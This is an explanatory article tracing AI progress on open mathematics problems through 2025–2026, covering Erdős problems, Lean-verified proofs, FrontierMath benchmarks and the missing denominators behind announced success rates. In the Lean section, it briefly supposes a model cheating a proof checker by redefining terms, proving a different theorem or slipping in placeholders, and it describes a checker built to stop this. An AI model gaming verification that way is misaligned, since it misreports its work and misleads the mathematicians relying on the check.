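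Sellke wrote in October that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, went further in a post that he later deleted, announcing that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Bloom, who called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom didn't know about.

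On Bloom's site, "open" only means that he doesn't know of a solution, as The Decoder explains. Sawhney and Sellke define it similarly in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), as meaning roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed. At the end of October 2025, the site marked 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Sawhney eventually found the solution to one problem in a 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

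Weil's claim that GPT-5 had solved Erdős problems was disproved within days, because the papers GPT-5 had found were public and showed that people had solved the problems first. If he had said that GPT-5 saved Sawhney a month of work, nobody could have disproved it. The smaller claim that GPT-5 was very good at searching the literature was still true. By early 2026, AI tools had helped to get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly through literature searches.

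### Seven hundred problems and five new answers

In the first week of December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent based on its Gemini model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia flagged 212 of its own answers as potentially correct, and human mathematicians graded those. The table follows *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026).

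| Stage | Problems remaining |
|---|---|
| Marked as open | 700 |
| Answer passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Graders could call it right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Also answered the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| No earlier solution found | 5 |
| Solved the whole problem | 2 |

Surprisingly, only 13 of Aletheia's 63 correct solutions answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 answered a different question, usually because Aletheia had misread an ambiguous definition or because the site or Erdős himself had left something out.

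The mathematicians spent longer checking whether answers were new than whether they were correct. They first counted nine new solutions, then cut the number to five after searching the literature more closely. Aletheia's answer to another problem, #397, was correct, but the problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 contest to select China's Olympiad team. Feng and colleagues thought that none of the five new solutions deserved its own research paper, and that people had quite possibly found all of them before without thinking them worth publishing.

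Five out of 700 is 0.7%, but that is only a rough success rate. Some of the problems already had published solutions, so nobody could still be the first to solve them, and Aletheia may have discarded correct answers.

### The public record

So many people were announcing AI solutions by the end of 2025 that Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, started a public page to keep track of them. It separates problems that AI solved alone from those where it worked with people, built on published results or only found an old solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, gives the counts up to 30 June 2026:

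- 57 problems where AI worked alone
- 24 where AI's result stands alongside one in the literature
- 37 where AI built on the literature
- 116 where people and AI worked together
- 77 where AI searched the literature

The sorting prevents a repeat of Weil's mistake by separating rediscoveries from discoveries. Entries can also move between categories, as when mathematicians found earlier solutions to problems #281, #333 and #1026 after people had announced AI's solutions as new. But the record doesn't include the number of problems that people tried and failed to solve with AI, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

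The first case to survive this scrutiny was problem #728, in January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro found the argument, and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, wrote a version that a computer could check. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the response on Bloom's site. Some people thought the AI had relied on a human's observation, until Tao vouched that it had not. Then a forum user called KoishiChan, who had often found older proofs of problems that AI was supposed to have solved, looked for one and found none.

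Tao called the result evidence of a "genuine increase in capability" in recent months, but noted that the literature contained similar results proved by similar methods. Kevin Barreto, who helped produce the solution and is a co-author of the paper by Feng and colleagues, also stressed that its argument closely follows earlier human work.

### What Lean can check

Aristotle's version of the proof was in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the theorem and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust the author, which matters when the author is a model that can produce a long, convincing argument containing a mistake.

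A model could still cheat by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, proving a slightly different theorem, or inserting a placeholder that makes Lean accept a gap. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses a checker called Comparator to prevent this. Comparator compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel.

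Lean can't check whether the trusted copy matches what people meant. Suppose a mathematician asks for infinitely many cases in which two high powers of whole numbers add up to a third, but forgets to require that the three numbers have no common factor. Then 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ gives a case for every n. Lean would accept the proof, even though it would be worthless. Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important, or how much a person helped.

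The check can also make a model look worse than it is. Lean's library of known mathematics is incomplete, so a model with a correct argument may reach its spending limit while formalizing the standard results it needs.

### FrontierMath over the same months

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, avoids the question of whether a result is new by using problems that its authors have solved but not published. Its hardest tier has 50 research-level problems, some of which take experts weeks. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, or six of the 48 problems tested. The standard error was about five points, so the model's one-problem lead over Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was too small to be meaningful. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

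Models earn points on FrontierMath for correct final answers, not for proofs. Our World in Data notes that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems. This calls for some caution about the exact scores of OpenAI's models, but it can hardly explain a rise of 85 points.

In October 2025, the benchmark was a much better guide to what models could do than Weil's post. It indicated that the best models could answer about one in eight very hard questions with known answers. They had solved none of the ten open problems in the announcement. A year later, a near-perfect score was a poor guide to how many open problems a model could solve.

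### Why announcements can't give a success rate

Epoch AI and Bloom built FrontierMath Erdős to measure that directly. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that he considered the most interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but the attempt cost $405, so it didn't count.

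Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", and the table shows how much the denominator matters. Its first row comes from *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers whose writers made substantial use of AI.

| Set of problems | Number | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems named in papers that used AI | 717 | At most 521 | At most 73% |
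| Erdős problems that Aletheia tried | 700 | 5, some only in part | 0.7% |
| Erdős statements already written in Lean | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 | About 4,000 | About 234 | 6% |

The rows cover different models, budgets and problems, so the last four don't form a trend. In each of those four, someone tried AI on a known list and counted the failures, and AI solved between 0.7% and 6% of the problems. The rate in the first row is at least ten times higher because mathematicians rarely write a paper about a problem that AI failed to solve.

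The last row comes from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI released results on 372 problems and said that 63% were full solutions. The release included complete Lean proofs for 42%. Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. They note that 372 out of 4,000 (about 9%) is well below the 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

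Readers could not have worked out the success rate without the figure of 4,000, because a company would have about 240 proofs to publish whether its model solved 6% of 4,000 problems or 60% of 400.

### Six successes out of six, and one out of three

Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts at the same 68 conjectures, with bigger budgets and different settings. The model solved five of them at least once.

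| Conjecture | Solved in | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

Problem #1 was probably the oldest open Erdős problem, dating from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. When the numbers double each time, as these do, the largest is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős suspected that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and the best construction before 2026 had brought it down to about 22%. GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like.

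That proof shows that the model can solve a famous problem people had worked on for decades, but not how often it succeeds, because the proof would look the same if it had come on the thousandth attempt. On the 61 conjectures in the table, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7%, but the results were uneven, since it solved #74 every time and never solved most of the others.

GPT-6 Astra disproved an Erdős conjecture for $47, but that figure alone badly understates the price. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved.

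A model that solves a problem one time in three will fail three attempts in a row about 30% of the time, so GPT-6 Astra may have been able to solve some of the 56 unsolved conjectures. Some of them were later solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. The solvers had different budgets and methods, and the page counts solutions by people as well as by AI.

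### From May to November 2026

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's claim about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, and said that Claude Fable 5 had found it. Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified the counterexample by the next morning.

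The Jacobian claim was about as easy to check as an anecdote can be. The conjecture says that if a polynomial map passes a certain test on its derivatives, another polynomial map can undo it. A counterexample is an explicit formula that passes the test but sends two different points to the same place. Anyone with algebra software can confirm both facts in minutes, and the check doesn't depend on how Alpöge or Claude came up with the formula.

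On 1 August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Its release of 6 October included a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros in a certain vertical strip lie on its center line. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin sliver at the edges of the strip, and the new proof ruled them out in a quarter of it. The release also included a Lean proof whose statement takes nine lines, which left little room for a trick in the wording.

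Three weeks later, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus. *OpenAI宣布三项科学新成果 数学与计算机成果通过Lean验证* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体, reports that the result also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. Lean has checked this proof too. On 20 November, Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

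Announcements like these could still give a false picture of mathematics as a whole, because companies publish their successes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) examined the 100 open problems that papers mention most often, a list no AI company had chosen. In the previous six months, 32 of them had been resolved, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade, so AI was not just good at finding counterexamples.

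Even this count is not a success rate for any one model, since several companies and many mathematicians were working on the same problems. It does show that the announced results were not all for obscure problems, whereas most of the AI solutions in January were.

### Who saw it coming

In December 2025, Live Science quoted Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean. He asked whether AI systems had ever told us anything interesting that we didn't already know, and said "the answer is no". The article also quoted a more enthusiastic speaker, some of whose colleagues thought the models were approaching mathematical genius. The public evidence at the time supported Buzzard. In July 2026, he told Fortune that the Jacobian result made for "a big day".

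In January 2026, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto put the models at about "the level of a contest problem". This was a fair summary that month, when mathematicians learned that one Erdős problem was close to an old contest question. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Litt's view was obsolete by May, when OpenAI announced the unit distance result.

Buzzard and Litt described the models they had seen and gave no date or probability for what would come next. Their descriptions were accurate at the time but out of date within months. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that few mathematicians had expected AI to win Olympiad medals as early as it did in 2025, and that those who then tried the models on their own work were the first to notice that the models could help with research. This resembles Mollick's case for experienced users,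 though these users could support their impressions with proofs.

Experts were still surprised in October 2026, even after the summer's results. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses to OpenAI's release. Tim Santens had thought of the result on the zeta function as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was "stunned" that two of the proofs used his technique on problems he thought could not be further apart. Experts may judge existing results very well and still be poor at predicting how soon the next one will come.

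These sources can be judged by whether AI went on to solve important open problems, which it clearly had by December 2026. Weil's post doesn't count as a correct prediction, because it was about GPT-5, which had not solved the ten problems. The earliest correct public warning was the checked solution to #728 in January, together with Tao's interpretation of it, four months before the unit distance result. It showed that AI could solve an open problem on its own, but not that a third of the most-discussed problems would be solved by the end of the year. FrontierMath scores pointed in the right direction from October 2025 onwards, though they measured performance on problems with known answers. Adamczewski and Bloom's 3% was the most careful estimate of a success rate, but it applied to one model with one attempt and $300 per problem. Within two months, a quarter of their list had been solved.
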